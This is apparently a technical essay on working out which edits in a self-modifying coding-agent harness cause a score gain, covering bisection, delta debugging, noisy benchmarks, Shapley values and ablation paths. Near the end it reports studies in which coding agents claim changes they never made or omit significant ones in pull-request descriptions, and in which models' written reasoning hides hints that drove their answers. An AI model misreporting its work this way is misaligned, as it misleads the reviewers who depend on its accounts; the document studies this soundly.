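Bisection identifies only one edit, even when the outcome depends on several. Suppose a lineage adds eight edits in order, and an outcome requires both edit 3 and edit 6. Bisection tests the versions after edits 4, 6 and 5, finds the outcome only in the version after edit 6, and so identifies edit 6. The outcome first appeared there, but edit 6 would not have produced it without edit 3. If the system had made the same edits in reverse order, bisection would have identified edit 3.

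### Delta debugging

Delta debugging can find edits that act together, and it does not require a record of the order in which edits were made. Zeller (1999) introduced it in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* with an example from his own work. A new release of GDB, a widely used debugger, no longer worked with the graphical front end he had written. 178,000 lines had changed between the two releases, and he had no record of the order. He split the difference into 8,721 pieces. Rebuilding the program took about six minutes, so trying the pieces one at a time would have taken 37 days.

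Delta debugging took 470 tests over 48 hours to find the cause, which was a change from "arguments" to "argument list" in one message. The front end could not read the new wording. Zeller records most of the first 457 tests as unresolved, rather than as passes or failures, because an arbitrary selection of changes seldom produces a program that builds. Keeping related changes together, by directory, file and shared names, reduced the search to 289 tests. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) reduced it to 97 by also grouping changes by function. How well a change is split therefore affects the number of tests needed as well as the meaning of the result.

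The version in general use is the ddmin algorithm. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applies it to inputs that crash programs, but it works equally well on edits. The algorithm starts with a set of edits that produces some outcome, splits the set into two parts and tests each part alone. If one part produces the outcome, the algorithm discards the rest and starts again on that part. If neither does, it splits the set into smaller parts and tests each one alone, then tests the set with each part removed in turn. If the outcome still occurs without a part, the algorithm discards that part. It stops when each part is a single edit and none can be removed without losing the outcome.

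Suppose a change consists of eight edits, where edit 3 is the log from the invented example at the start and edit 6 is the guard. The agent passes one particular task only when both of these edits are present.

| Test | Edits applied | Task passed? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 3 4; then 5 6 7 8 | No, no | Split into four pairs |
| 3–6 | Each pair alone | No, four times | Try leaving out one pair |
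| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Yes | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | Yes | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No, four times | Try leaving out one edit |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | No | Keep 3 |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | Yes | Drop 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | Yes | Drop 5 and stop |

The search takes 16 tests, compared with 254 for every combination except none and all of the edits. Half of the 16 are unnecessary if adding edits never destroys the outcome, which Zeller calls monotony. For example, edits 1 to 4 together don't produce the outcome, so edits 1 and 2 alone can't either. His original algorithm is about as quick on this problem. When neither half produces the outcome, it searches each half while keeping the other applied. His paper lists seven tests for this pair, but ruling out edit 5 strictly requires an eighth, with edits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

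According to Zeller's preprint *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests for n edits, or 88 tests for eight edits. If a single edit is responsible and every set containing it produces the outcome, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or 6 for eight edits.

### What "minimal" guarantees

The set that ddmin returns is minimal only in the sense that dropping any single edit from it loses the outcome. A smaller set may still produce the outcome. Suppose the search has narrowed the candidates to the log, the guard and the two storage edits, and tries dropping one at a time. Removing either storage edit alone crashes the program, so both look essential, although removing them together would do no harm. ddmin would have removed them earlier if they had been in the same part. Ruling out every smaller set takes 2ᵏ − 2 tests for k remaining edits, or 1,022 for ten, so ddmin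 doesn't attempt it.

There may also be more than one such set. Zeller's preprint describes a crash in the GCC compiler that disappeared when all 31 of GCC's documented optimisation options were applied. Delta debugging took 7 tests to find one option that prevented the crash. With that option removed from the list, another 7 tests found a second. Anyone who had stopped after the first search would have concluded that the other 30 options had no effect on the crash. It is therefore worth removing the edits each search finds and checking whether the outcome persists.

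The result also depends on how narrowly the experimenter defines the outcome. For an input that crashed FLEX, a text-processing utility, the minimal version was 2,121 characters long if any crash counted, but 6,749 if the crash had to occur at the same place in the program. Likewise, if a search requires only that a program solve 55 benchmark tasks, it may end with one that solves a different set of 55.

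Program repair was an early use of this kind of minimising. GenProg, a 2009 system, evolved patches by mutating and recombining existing code, which left them full of irrelevant edits. It then used delta debugging to remove everything the tests didn't require. AtomicCommitBench, a recent benchmark for AI agents, uses a simpler method: it reverses one commit at a time in the finished code and reruns selected tests to see which fail (Jiang et al.).

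Minimising keeps only what the tests check. In another of Jiang and colleagues' cases, an agent added a call that marked part of a document as processed, but put it too early, so it erased data the program still needed. One repair attempt deleted the call. The broken test passed again, but three others failed because they relied on the call. Without those three tests, a minimiser would have removed the call as unnecessary.

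### When the outcome is a noisy score

Bisection and delta debugging both need a yes or no after each test, so an experimenter using a benchmark score has to set a threshold. If the parent averages 40 and the child 44, any version scoring above 42 can be counted as having the gain. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a single run will fall on the wrong side of the threshold 25% of the time. Bisecting 100 versions takes 7 such tests, and one wrong answer permanently rules out the version that introduced the gain, so the search succeeds only 13% of the time. Averaging 13 runs per version cuts the error to about 1% and raises the success rate to 94%, but takes 91 runs in total.

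A threshold causes a different problem when several edits each contribute part of the gain. Suppose eight edits each add 2 points, for a total of 16, and the search must preserve at least half of the gain. Any four edits meet this threshold, so there are 70 minimal sets. Delta debugging tests edits 1 to 4 first, finds that they are enough, and can't remove any of them. It therefore returns those four and drops the others, which are worth just as much. Requiring the full 16 points would keep all eight, but random variation would then make even the complete program fall short of the threshold in about half of its tests. For gains like these, it makes more sense to measure how much each edit contributes, which a search for a minimal set cannot do.

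If the gain does come from one place in an ordered history, there are better ways to handle noisy results than a fixed number of reruns. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method used at Google for flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Rerunning every test made bisection more accurate only up to a point, while the computation required kept rising. The method instead gives each version a probability of being the culprit, updates all the probabilities after each run, and then tests near the point where the accumulated probability reaches one half. Later runs can therefore outweigh a misleading result. In a study of more than 13,000 test breakages, the method located culprits more accurately than bisection.

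Google's method assumes that broken code never passes, but a weaker agent can pass by luck. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) presents a tool that allows for both good code failing and broken code passing, for cases such as a model whose success rate on an evaluation has dropped from 95% to 75%. In the worked example, four commits are equally suspect, at 25% each. The program fails 20% of the time before the culprit commit and 80% of the time after it. The second-oldest commit is tested once and fails. The probability of that failure is 0.8 if the culprit is one of the two older commits and 0.2 if it is one of the two newer ones. Multiplying each 25% by the matching probability and rescaling gives 40% for each older commit and 10% for each newer one, whereas ordinary bisection would have ruled out the newer two permanently.

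The tool can also estimate the two failure rates as it runs, and it chooses the test that should reduce the uncertainty most. It still assumes a single change point, so it doesn't fit a lineage that improved in six small steps.

Probabilistic delta debugging speeds up the search through unordered edits. Methods such as ProbDD, which *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) analyses, use probabilities to choose which subsets to test. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) uses them to skip tests that are unlikely to succeed. Both approaches assume each test result is correct, so when scores are noisy, the experimenter still has to repeat the runs, and should score the final set again on new runs to avoid selection bias.

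### Allowing one edit per round

A self-modifying system can avoid the search by making only one edit at a time. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) did this with a tool that shows coding agents which existing tests their changes might break. In each round of the loop, a Claude agent read the history of earlier attempts and made one change to the tool. If the tool's own tests failed, the loop undid the change. Otherwise, a small coding model used the tool on 5 to 25 SWE-bench tasks. If the new version solved more tasks than the best so far, the loop saved it. If it solved fewer, the loop went back to the best version, and if it tied, the loop continued from the new version.

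In the published run of 15 rounds on 10 tasks, the loop accepted four changes. The first cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20, and the share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 50%. The second, in round 5, gave the agent a ready-made list linking source files to tests, and the share rose to 60%. The other two, in rounds 12 and 13, left it at 60%.

This record is much easier to interpret than a single result for all four changes together, but it establishes less than it seems to. A single run on ten tasks can't produce a score of 12%, so the starting figure must come from other tasks or from an average over several runs. The jump to 50% is large enough that the shorter instructions probably did help, unless the ten tasks were unusually easy. The rise to 60% is a difference of one task, far below the six flips that a significance test needs. The number of tasks solved stayed the same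 after each of the last two changes, although the share of tasks for which the agent produced any patch rose from 70% to 80% with the second of them. On 25 separate tasks, the score was 32% with the finished tool and 24% without it, a difference of two tasks, with four gained and two lost.

A single change per round can also contain several edits. The old instructions described a procedure in nine phases, and the new ones say to fix the bug, look up the related tests and run them. Alonso and colleagues conclude that the small model could not use such a long text, and they cite earlier experiments in which length alone didn't explain the results. But the rewrite changed both the length and the advice, so finding out which deletion mattered would require splitting it into separate edits.

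The loop's greater weakness is that it can miss edits that work only together. A rule that accepts only improvements would reject the guard if it came before the log, because the guard alone changes nothing. TDAD continues from ties, so such an edit can stay in place while later rounds try others. But the published algorithm doesn't save a tie as the new best version, so the next round that scores worse removes the tied edit too. Since 11 of 15 rounds were reverted, the second edit would have to come soon after the first. The two storage edits would be reverted immediately, because each crashes the program when made alone.

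There is little direct evidence of how much this restriction hurts performance. The one-edit-per-round version of MemPro did worse than the full system, but it also couldn't revise its edits. A looser rule would allow several edits per round if they served one purpose, so both storage edits, or the log and the guard, would count as a single change. The loop could then find such pairs, but it would measure only their joint effect.

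## Dividing the effect among edits that interact

An experimenter who knows the combined effect of several edits may still want a separate figure for each, to decide which to keep or reuse elsewhere. When edits interact, several reasonable ways of calculating that figure give different results, even if every score is exact.

In this invented example, a coding agent's harness has three edits. Edit A gives the agent a tool that runs a project's tests, edit B adds notes on common mistakes, and edit C makes the agent check its work before finishing. The scores below are averages over enough runs that noise doesn't affect them.

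| Edits present | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A | 66 |
| B | 64 |
| C | 59 |
| A and B | 67 |
| A and C | 67 |
| B and C | 64 |
| A, B and C | 70 |

Together the edits gain 10 tasks.

### Adding, removing and stacking edits

Add-one-in measures each edit on top of the original program. Leave-one-out measures what the finished program loses without it. With S for the score, as before:

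add-one-in effect of i = S(i alone) − S(none)

leave-one-out effect of i = S(all) − S(all except i)

Add-one-in gives +6 for A, +4 for B and −1 for C. Leave-one-out gives +6, +3 and +3. Edit C therefore looks harmful by the first method and as useful as B by the second. In the original program, the agent has little to check its work against, so the check that C adds uses up model calls and the agent solves one fewer task. Once the agent has tests to run and a list of mistakes to look for, the same check helps it solve three more tasks.

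Both figures for C are correct. The −1 is the effect of adding C to the original program, and the +3 is how much the finished program would lose without it. A system would therefore reject C if it tried it in the first round but keep it if it tried it last.

The add-one-in effects total 9 and the leave-one-out effects total 12, but the actual gain is 10. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares the same methods for investment strategies and gives an extreme case, in which either of two features is enough to produce the whole gain. Add-one-in credits each feature with all of it, so the total is twice the real gain. Leave-one-out credits each with zero, because the other feature still produces the whole gain when one is removed. Anyone who deleted both features because of those zeros would lose the whole gain.

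Edits that depend on each other produce the opposite error. The log and the guard together gained 15 tasks. Add-one-in gives 2 for the log and 0 for the guard, while leave-one-out gives 15 and 13.

One-after-another addition avoids the mismatch. The experimenter puts the edits in some order, adds them one at a time and credits each with the change in score when it arrives:

effect of i in that order = S(earlier edits and i) − S(earlier edits)

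These effects always add up to the full gain, because each step starts from the score at which the last one ended. A lineage with one edit per step provides them at no extra cost, and MemPro's series of rising scores has the same form. The drawback is that the figures depend on the order:

| Order of addition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +6 | +1 | +3 |
| A, C, B | +6 | +3 | +1 |
| B, A, C | +3 | +4 | +3 |
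| B, C, A | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | +8 | +3 | −1 |
| C, B, A | +6 | +5 | −1 |
| Average | +5.83 | +3.33 | +0.83 |

The effect of order can be much larger than this. In an example from processor design, *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) shrinks two parts of a large processor: the caches, which hold recently used data, and the load queue, which holds reads from memory that are still in progress. When the caches shrink first, the smaller load queue appears to do about nine times as much harm as the smaller caches, but when the load queue shrinks first, it appears to do almost no harm. Either part can compensate for the other, so the test program slows down badly only when both are small.

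For n edits, each of these three methods needs scores for n + 1 programs, or four in the example.

### Testing every combination

A full factorial design scores every combination of edits, which takes 2ⁿ programs: 8 for three edits, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. In return, it shows how the edits interact. The interaction between A and B is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

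S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none) = 67 − 66 − 64 + 60 = −3

The test tool and the notes repair some of the same tasks, so together they gain three fewer tasks than the sum of their separate effects. The same calculation gives +2 for A with C and +1 for B with C. One more task is gained only when all three edits are present. The separate effects and these interactions add up to the total gain: 6 + 4 − 1 − 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10.

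Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because each one is calculated from more scores, all of them noisy. Suppose each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the typical setup that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The standard error would be 2.1 points for a difference between two scores and 3.0 points for an interaction between two edits, which uses four scores. Running each program only once would not reliably detect any of the interactions in the example.

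### The Shapley value

The averages in the last row of the table of orders are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. An edit's Shapley value is its effect on arrival, averaged over every order in which the edits could be added. For three edits there are 3! = 6 orders, but for ten there are more than 3.6 million. Many orders repeat the same comparison, so there is a shorter formula:

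Shapley value of i = Σ [ t! (n − t − 1)! / n! ] × [ S(T and i) − S(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other edits, including the empty set, and t is the number of edits in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edits in T come before i. For C, the fraction is 1/3 when no other edit is present, 1/6 when only A is, 1/6 when only B is, and 1/3 when both are, so C's value is (−1)/3 + 1/6 + 0/6 + 3/3 = 0.83.

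You can also get the same result by adding an edit's add-one-in effect to an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. For C, this is −1 plus half of its +2 interaction with A, half of its +1 interaction with B and a third of the +1 interaction among all three edits, which again gives 0.83.

The Shapley value needs all 2ⁿ scores, but using them all makes it less noisy than a leave-one-out effect. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a leave-one-out effect from single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, while a Shapley value in the three-edit example has a standard error of 1.1. Even so, each of the eight programs would need about seven runs, or 56 full evaluations in total, for a Shapley value of 0.83 to be two standard errors above zero.

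### All 32 combinations of an agent's parts

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, applied the full factorial design to a language-model agent with five optional parts, each a block of text in its prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on each step. Liu scored all 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is now dated.

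The bare agent scored 0.047, the agent with all five parts 0.210, and the agent with tool use alone 0.284. The Shapley values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The values add up to the difference between the full agent's score and the bare agent's, apart from rounding.

The large value for tool use comes partly from how Liu divided the agent. The tool-use block also contains the command for submitting an answer, so an agent without it lacks both the search tools and the proper way to finish. Liu acknowledges that the value includes the effects of both.

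Some parts seemed to change from harmful to helpful depending on what else was present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.09 when planning and reflection were also present. None of the 20 largest discrepancies of this kind was individually significant after correction for 325 comparisons, and repeated runs suggest that noise exaggerated some of the effects. In the first run, adding structured reasoning and reflection together to the tool-using agent raised its score by 0.126 more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over ten random seeds, the surplus was 0.045, about a third as large.

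Leave-one-out was no more stable. Removing the memory block improved the full agent by 0.044 in the first run but made it worse by 0.007 over ten seeds.

Liu also found that a formula giving each part one fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores and predicted scores better than a formula with pairwise interactions. This is weak evidence about whether interactions among the other four parts matter, because whether the agent has the tool-use block explains 86% of the variation on its own.

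An experimenter who can't test every combination might add parts greedily, choosing the best addition at each step and stopping when nothing helps. Liu argues that this fails on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because every addition to tool use lowers accuracy. The published scores contradict this. Adding reflection raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best result of any combination.

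### Agentic Harness Engineering

Researchers who publish a self-modifying system rarely test every combination of its edits. A more typical analysis appears in Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, which describes a system that rewrites the harness of a coding agent. The harness has seven types of component, each stored in its own files:

- the system prompt, which applies to every task
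- tool descriptions, which the model reads to learn how to use its tools
- tool implementations, the code that the tools run
- middleware, code that steps in between the agent's actions
- skills, instructions that the agent loads when they are relevant
- sub-agent configurations, for delegating part of a task
- long-term memory, lessons that carry over between tasks

The starting harness, or seed, has little more than a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands. In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice, and a second agent examines the records and reports why attempts failed or succeeded. A third agent reads the reports, edits the files and saves each edit as a separate commit, with a prediction of the tasks it will affect. After the next round, the system compares the results with the predictions and reverts edits that did not work. All three agents use GPT-5.4.

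Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the share of tasks solved on TerminalBench-2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. All 89 tasks guided the edits, so they form a search set. To find out where the gain came from, Lin, Liu and colleagues took four evolved layers of the best harness and put each one into the seed by itself:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Change from seed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | – |
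| Seed with evolved memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Seed with evolved tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Seed with evolved middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Seed with evolved system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, well above the full gain of 7.3. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers interfere with each other. They argue that the memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so an agent with all three wastes turns repeating the same checks. As evidence, they report that the seed with evolved memory solved 63.3% of the 30 hardest tasks, which require long sequences of steps, while the full harness solved 53.3%.

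The explanation is plausible, but comparing 11.1 with 7.3 exaggerates the discrepancy because it omits the loss from the system prompt. With that loss included, the four changes add up to 8.8 points. In tasks, the changes are +5, +3, +2 and −2, for a total of 8, compared with 6.5 for the full harness (a half-task is possible because that score averages two runs). The discrepancy is therefore 1.5 tasks out of 89.

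Noise could easily produce a discrepancy that small. The four single-layer scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which is consistent with one run each. If two runs of the same harness disagree on 11.5% of tasks, as in *WatchPoint*, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 2.3 tasks. At 22%, the rate implied by Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the standard deviation is 3.1 tasks. The discrepancy combines six noisy scores and counts the seed's score three times, so its standard error is between 7 and 9 tasks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the layers interfere, reinforce each other or simply add up.

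The changes for single layers are also uncertain. Memory's gain of 5 tasks has a standard error of about 3 to 4. On the hardest tasks, memory alone solved 19 and the full harness solved 16, a difference too small to support an explanation about repeated checks. Counting how many turns each harness spends on verification would test that explanation more directly.

The total gain of 6.5 tasks is more than twice its standard error of 2.3 to 3.1, but selection bias has probably inflated it. The 77.0% comes from the same evaluation that made the eighth round the best of the run, rather than from a fresh test. If all ten rounds had produced equally good harnesses, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 2.5 to 3.4 tasks better than it was. The harness also beat the seed with other models, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

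The loss from the system prompt also has more than one possible explanation. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the other three layers and not from the prompt. But the prompt may resemble edit C, which hurts when added to the original program and helps in the finished one. They note that the agent's ability to follow the prompt's 79 lines of rules depends on the other layers. One rule, for instance, tells the agent not to delete or reset its results once a final check has passed. A guard in the evolved shell tool blocks commands that would do so, but an agent with the new prompt and the old tool lacks that guard. The loop introduced the rule and the guard together after the agent had twice rendered an image correctly and then deleted it while tidying up. In the next round, the agent tried to delete the image again, and the guard stopped it.

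All four swaps are add-one-in tests, so they do not show what the finished harness would lose without its new prompt. Restoring the old prompt in the full harness would measure that. A full factorial design for four layers needs 16 programs, and the experiment already includes six. Running the other ten twice each would take about as many task attempts as the ten rounds of the loop. The results would still apply to whole layers rather than individual edits, and a layer can contain a lot. The evolved shell tool has 1,364 lines, and the memory has 12 separate lessons.

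### When there are too many combinations

Thirty edits have about a billion combinations, so experimenters usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. They shuffle the edits, add them one at a time, record the change in score at each step, and repeat with a new order. Each edit's average change approaches its Shapley value, and within every order the changes add up to the full gain.

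The precision depends on how much an edit's effect varies with its position in the order. In the example, C's effect has a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the six orders. With the same spread, 50 random orders would give a standard error of 0.24 points, or 0.38 if every score also had fresh noise of 1.5 points. Using 50 orders requires up to 452 of the 1,024 possible programs for ten edits, and up to 1,452 of about a billion for thirty edits.

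When scores are noisy, trying a new order is usually better than repeating an old one. Both reduce the error from noise, but a new order also reduces the error from sampling too few orders.

Moehle and colleagues propose sampling single comparisons instead of whole orders. For each comparison, the experimenter picks an edit, draws a random number k between 0 and n − 1, chooses k of the other edits at random, and scores the program containing those k edits with and without the first one. In a numerical example with ten features, this gave smaller errors than sampling orders for the same number of programs. However, the estimates no longer add up exactly to the full gain unless the experimenter rescales them.

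Both methods save work by storing each program's score and reusing it when the same combination comes up again. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the parts of a prompt, warns that some of their guarantees can fail if the model produces a new answer each time. If the program with A scores 66 at the end of one step and 64 at the start of the next, the steps no longer add up to the total. Reusing stored scores makes them add up again, but it also carries each score's random error into every comparison that uses it, so an edit that does nothing will still receive a value other than zero.

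Sampling has already made it practical to study an agent's tools in this way. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different random subsets of its tools and estimates how much each tool contributes to the response. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the estimates were consistent between runs and distinguished relevant tools from irrelevant ones. They show which tools a response depended on, but not why one version of an agent outscores another.

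The main obstacle for self-modifying agents is the time that testing takes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues used more than 143 million evaluations to divide slowdowns among the parts of a processor, and finished in about an hour because a learned model predicted each result in under a millisecond. A round of Agentic Harness Engineering took about three hours, so testing 452 harnesses one after another at that rate would take about two months.

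### Combinations that do not run

Some of the programs needed to compute a Shapley value may crash, like the one with only one of the two storage edits. Suppose edit C calls code that edit A introduces, so the programs that include C without A (C alone, and B with C) fail to start. Recording those crashes as zeros gives A a Shapley value of 37, B 2.5 and C −29.5. These values add up to the correct total of 10 but mostly reflect the crashes.

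One solution is to average only over orders in which every intermediate program works. A must come before C, which leaves three of the six orders and gives A 5.00, B 2.67 and C 2.33. C's value is higher than before because these orders never add it to a program without the test tool. Moehle and colleagues cite an extension of the Shapley value for cases in which some combinations are not allowed, and note that it divides the effect differently.

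Another solution is to treat A and C as a single edit, which gives the pair 6.5 and B 3.5. This is the better choice if nobody would use C without A, but it doesn't separate their effects. Writing a small substitute for the missing code would keep all eight programs, although the substitute is itself an edit and can affect the score.

Leave-one-out has the same problem. If C depends on A, deleting A from the finished program requires deleting C too, which lowers the score from 70 to 64.

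### Ablation paths

Often the experimenter only wants to know which few changes produce most of the gain. Fawcett and Hoos (2016) developed a method for this in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*. They studied solvers, which are programs for hard logical and planning problems, after an automatic tuner had adjusted the solvers' many settings. The method starts from the default settings and tries each of the tuner's changes separately. It keeps the change that helps most, tries each remaining change on top of it, and continues until it reaches the tuned version. It skips any prohibited combination of settings.

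The result is an ablation path, a sequence of programs in which each step adds the most useful remaining change. For p changes, it needs at most p(p + 1)/2 programs besides the starting one, or 231 for 21 changes, compared with about 2.1 million combinations. In the three-edit example, adding A first raises the score from 60 to 66. Adding either B or C then raises it to 67, and the last edit brings it to 70. C appears to contribute 3 if it is added after B but 1 if it is added before, so the steps don't reliably measure what each edit is worth. They do show that A alone provides 6 of the 10 additional tasks.

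The method worked well on the solvers. For one called Spear, the tuner had changed 21 of 26 settings and cut the average time on new problems from 570 seconds to 1.3, counting each timed-out attempt as ten times the time limit. Changing just one setting, which controls how the solver chooses its next variable, produced 99.92% of that improvement. In all five cases that Fawcett and Hoos studied, one to four changes accounted for more than 95% of the gain.

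Racing the candidates in each round reduced the computation needed. All candidates run on one problem after another, and the method drops any that fall significantly behind. For CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, racing on at most 200 problems per round cut the computation from 32 processor-days to 4.6. Racing would reduce computation less on a typical agent harness, where edits differ by a few points, so the candidates would remain statistically tied for most of the race.

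Choosing the best candidate in every round can also cause selection bias, so Fawcett and Hoos scored the finished path on separate test problems. Because the method tests only one further change at a time, it can leave a useful pair like the log and the guard until late. They therefore also ran it backwards, starting from the tuned version and each time undoing the change whose removal hurt performance least. Removing either the log or the guard from the tuned version causes a large loss, so both would stay until near the end and stand out as important.

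### Which figure a decision needs

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other method satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in business statistics, lists four. The values must add up to the total effect. An edit that never changes the score must get zero. Two edits that have the same effect in every combination must get equal values. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each edit's value for it must be the sum of that edit's values for the other two. Because a benchmark score is an average over tasks, this last condition means that an edit's Shapley value is the average of its values on the individual tasks, which show where it helped.

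These are conditions for dividing a total fairly. They make sense if the edits came from different teams that will share a bonus, or if a report has to state how much of a 10-task gain to credit to each edit. A programmer deciding whether to delete an edit needs to know how deleting it will change the score, and has no total to divide.

| Decision | Figure needed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
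| Add C to the original program | Add-one-in effect | Lose 1 task |
| Delete C from the finished program | Leave-one-out effect | Lose 3 tasks |
| Delete both B and C | Score with all edits minus score with A | Lose 4 tasks |
| State C's share of the total gain | Shapley value | 0.83 of 10 tasks |
| Add C to a different program | That program's score with and without C | Not among the eight scores |

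Suppose the extra model calls for C's check are worth paying for only if they gain at least 2 tasks. Going by its Shapley value of 0.83, we would delete C, but deleting it would lose 3 tasks. Adding C changes the score by −1, 0, +1 or +3, depending on which other edits are already present, but never by 0.83.

Moehle and colleagues suggest that a manager might consider dropping features with negative attributions. Negative attributions can help in choosing which features to test, but they can't replace the test. In Liu's experiment, planning had the lowest Shapley value of the five parts, yet removing it from the full agent raised the score by only 0.003. Most of planning's harm came in combinations of parts that the full agent did not use.

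Leave-one-out effects can't be added together either. Deleting B or C alone lowers the score by 3 tasks, but deleting both lowers it by 4, not 6, because part of the benefit of each depends on the other. Anyone planning to delete several edits should score the program with all of them removed.

Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter divides the modification into edits. When A and C count as one edit, B's value rises from 3.33 to 3.50, although B and the programs are unchanged. Two analysts who split the rest of the modification differently can therefore report different values for the same edit.

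Reusing an edit elsewhere is the hardest case, because the new program may have parts that none of the tested combinations had. If nothing is known about the new program, an average over many combinations is a reasonable first guess. If the program already has a test tool but no notes on common mistakes, C's effect alongside A, which is +1, is a better guide. Publishing all eight scores would let later users look up the combination closest to their own program, which they couldn't do with only the three Shapley values.

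## Testing the reasons given for an edit

A measured effect shows how much an edit changed the score, but not how. The AI system that wrote the edit usually explains it in a commit message, a pull request or a log. The explanation may misdescribe the code, and even if it describes the code accurately, it can give the wrong reason for the improvement.

### Descriptions and code

Coding agents mostly describe their changes accurately. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents with the code and found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true rate is uncertain because the detector is crude. It checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed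 the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of its alarms were false.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 fully or partly inaccurate descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made. Some of these agents had probably described work they planned but never finished, since the paper advises reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Omissions are the bigger problem for attribution, because an experimenter who relies on the description won't test an edit it omits.

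*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used a language model to score how closely descriptions matched the code in meaning. Agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929. But a description can match the code closely and still give a false reason. In the bisection case from Jiang and colleagues, the commit message was right that some line breaks had been deleted but wrong that they were redundant. Neither study was designed to catch that kind of error.

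### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the output

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can show why a model made an edit only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the output. Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) with six kinds of hint, in which models often disclosed the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. Training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

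Other experiments change the reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't depend on the part that was changed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two possibilities as routes information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it.

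Some stated reasoning may still be reliable despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model may well need written reasoning to plan a change across several files, but not to justify a one-line change to a prompt.

*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that would also work for edits. The experimenter changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if a model's stated reason for raising a time limit is that many tasks had timed out, the experimenter can give it the same records without the timeouts. If the model still proposes the higher limit, it had some other reason.

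A stated reason can accurately reflect why the model made an edit and still be wrong about what the edit did. The model may really have raised the limit because of the timeouts, while the score rose for an unrelated reason. A justification invented afterwards can also turn out to be correct. Finding out why an edit worked therefore requires evidence about the edited program, not just about the model.

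### Turning a reason into a prediction

A reason for an edit can be tested if it implies which results should change. Agentic Harness Engineering, discussed in the previous section, requires such predictions. For each edit, the editing agent records in a change manifest the failure, its supposed cause, the files changed, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The agent also explains why it chose to edit, for example, a tool rather than the prompt.

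One entry from the first round concerns the tool that runs shell commands. The coding agent had been spending its time on long installations and repeatedly hitting the default five-minute limit. The edit let the agent set its own limit for each command, and the entry included a prediction that this would fix eight tasks.

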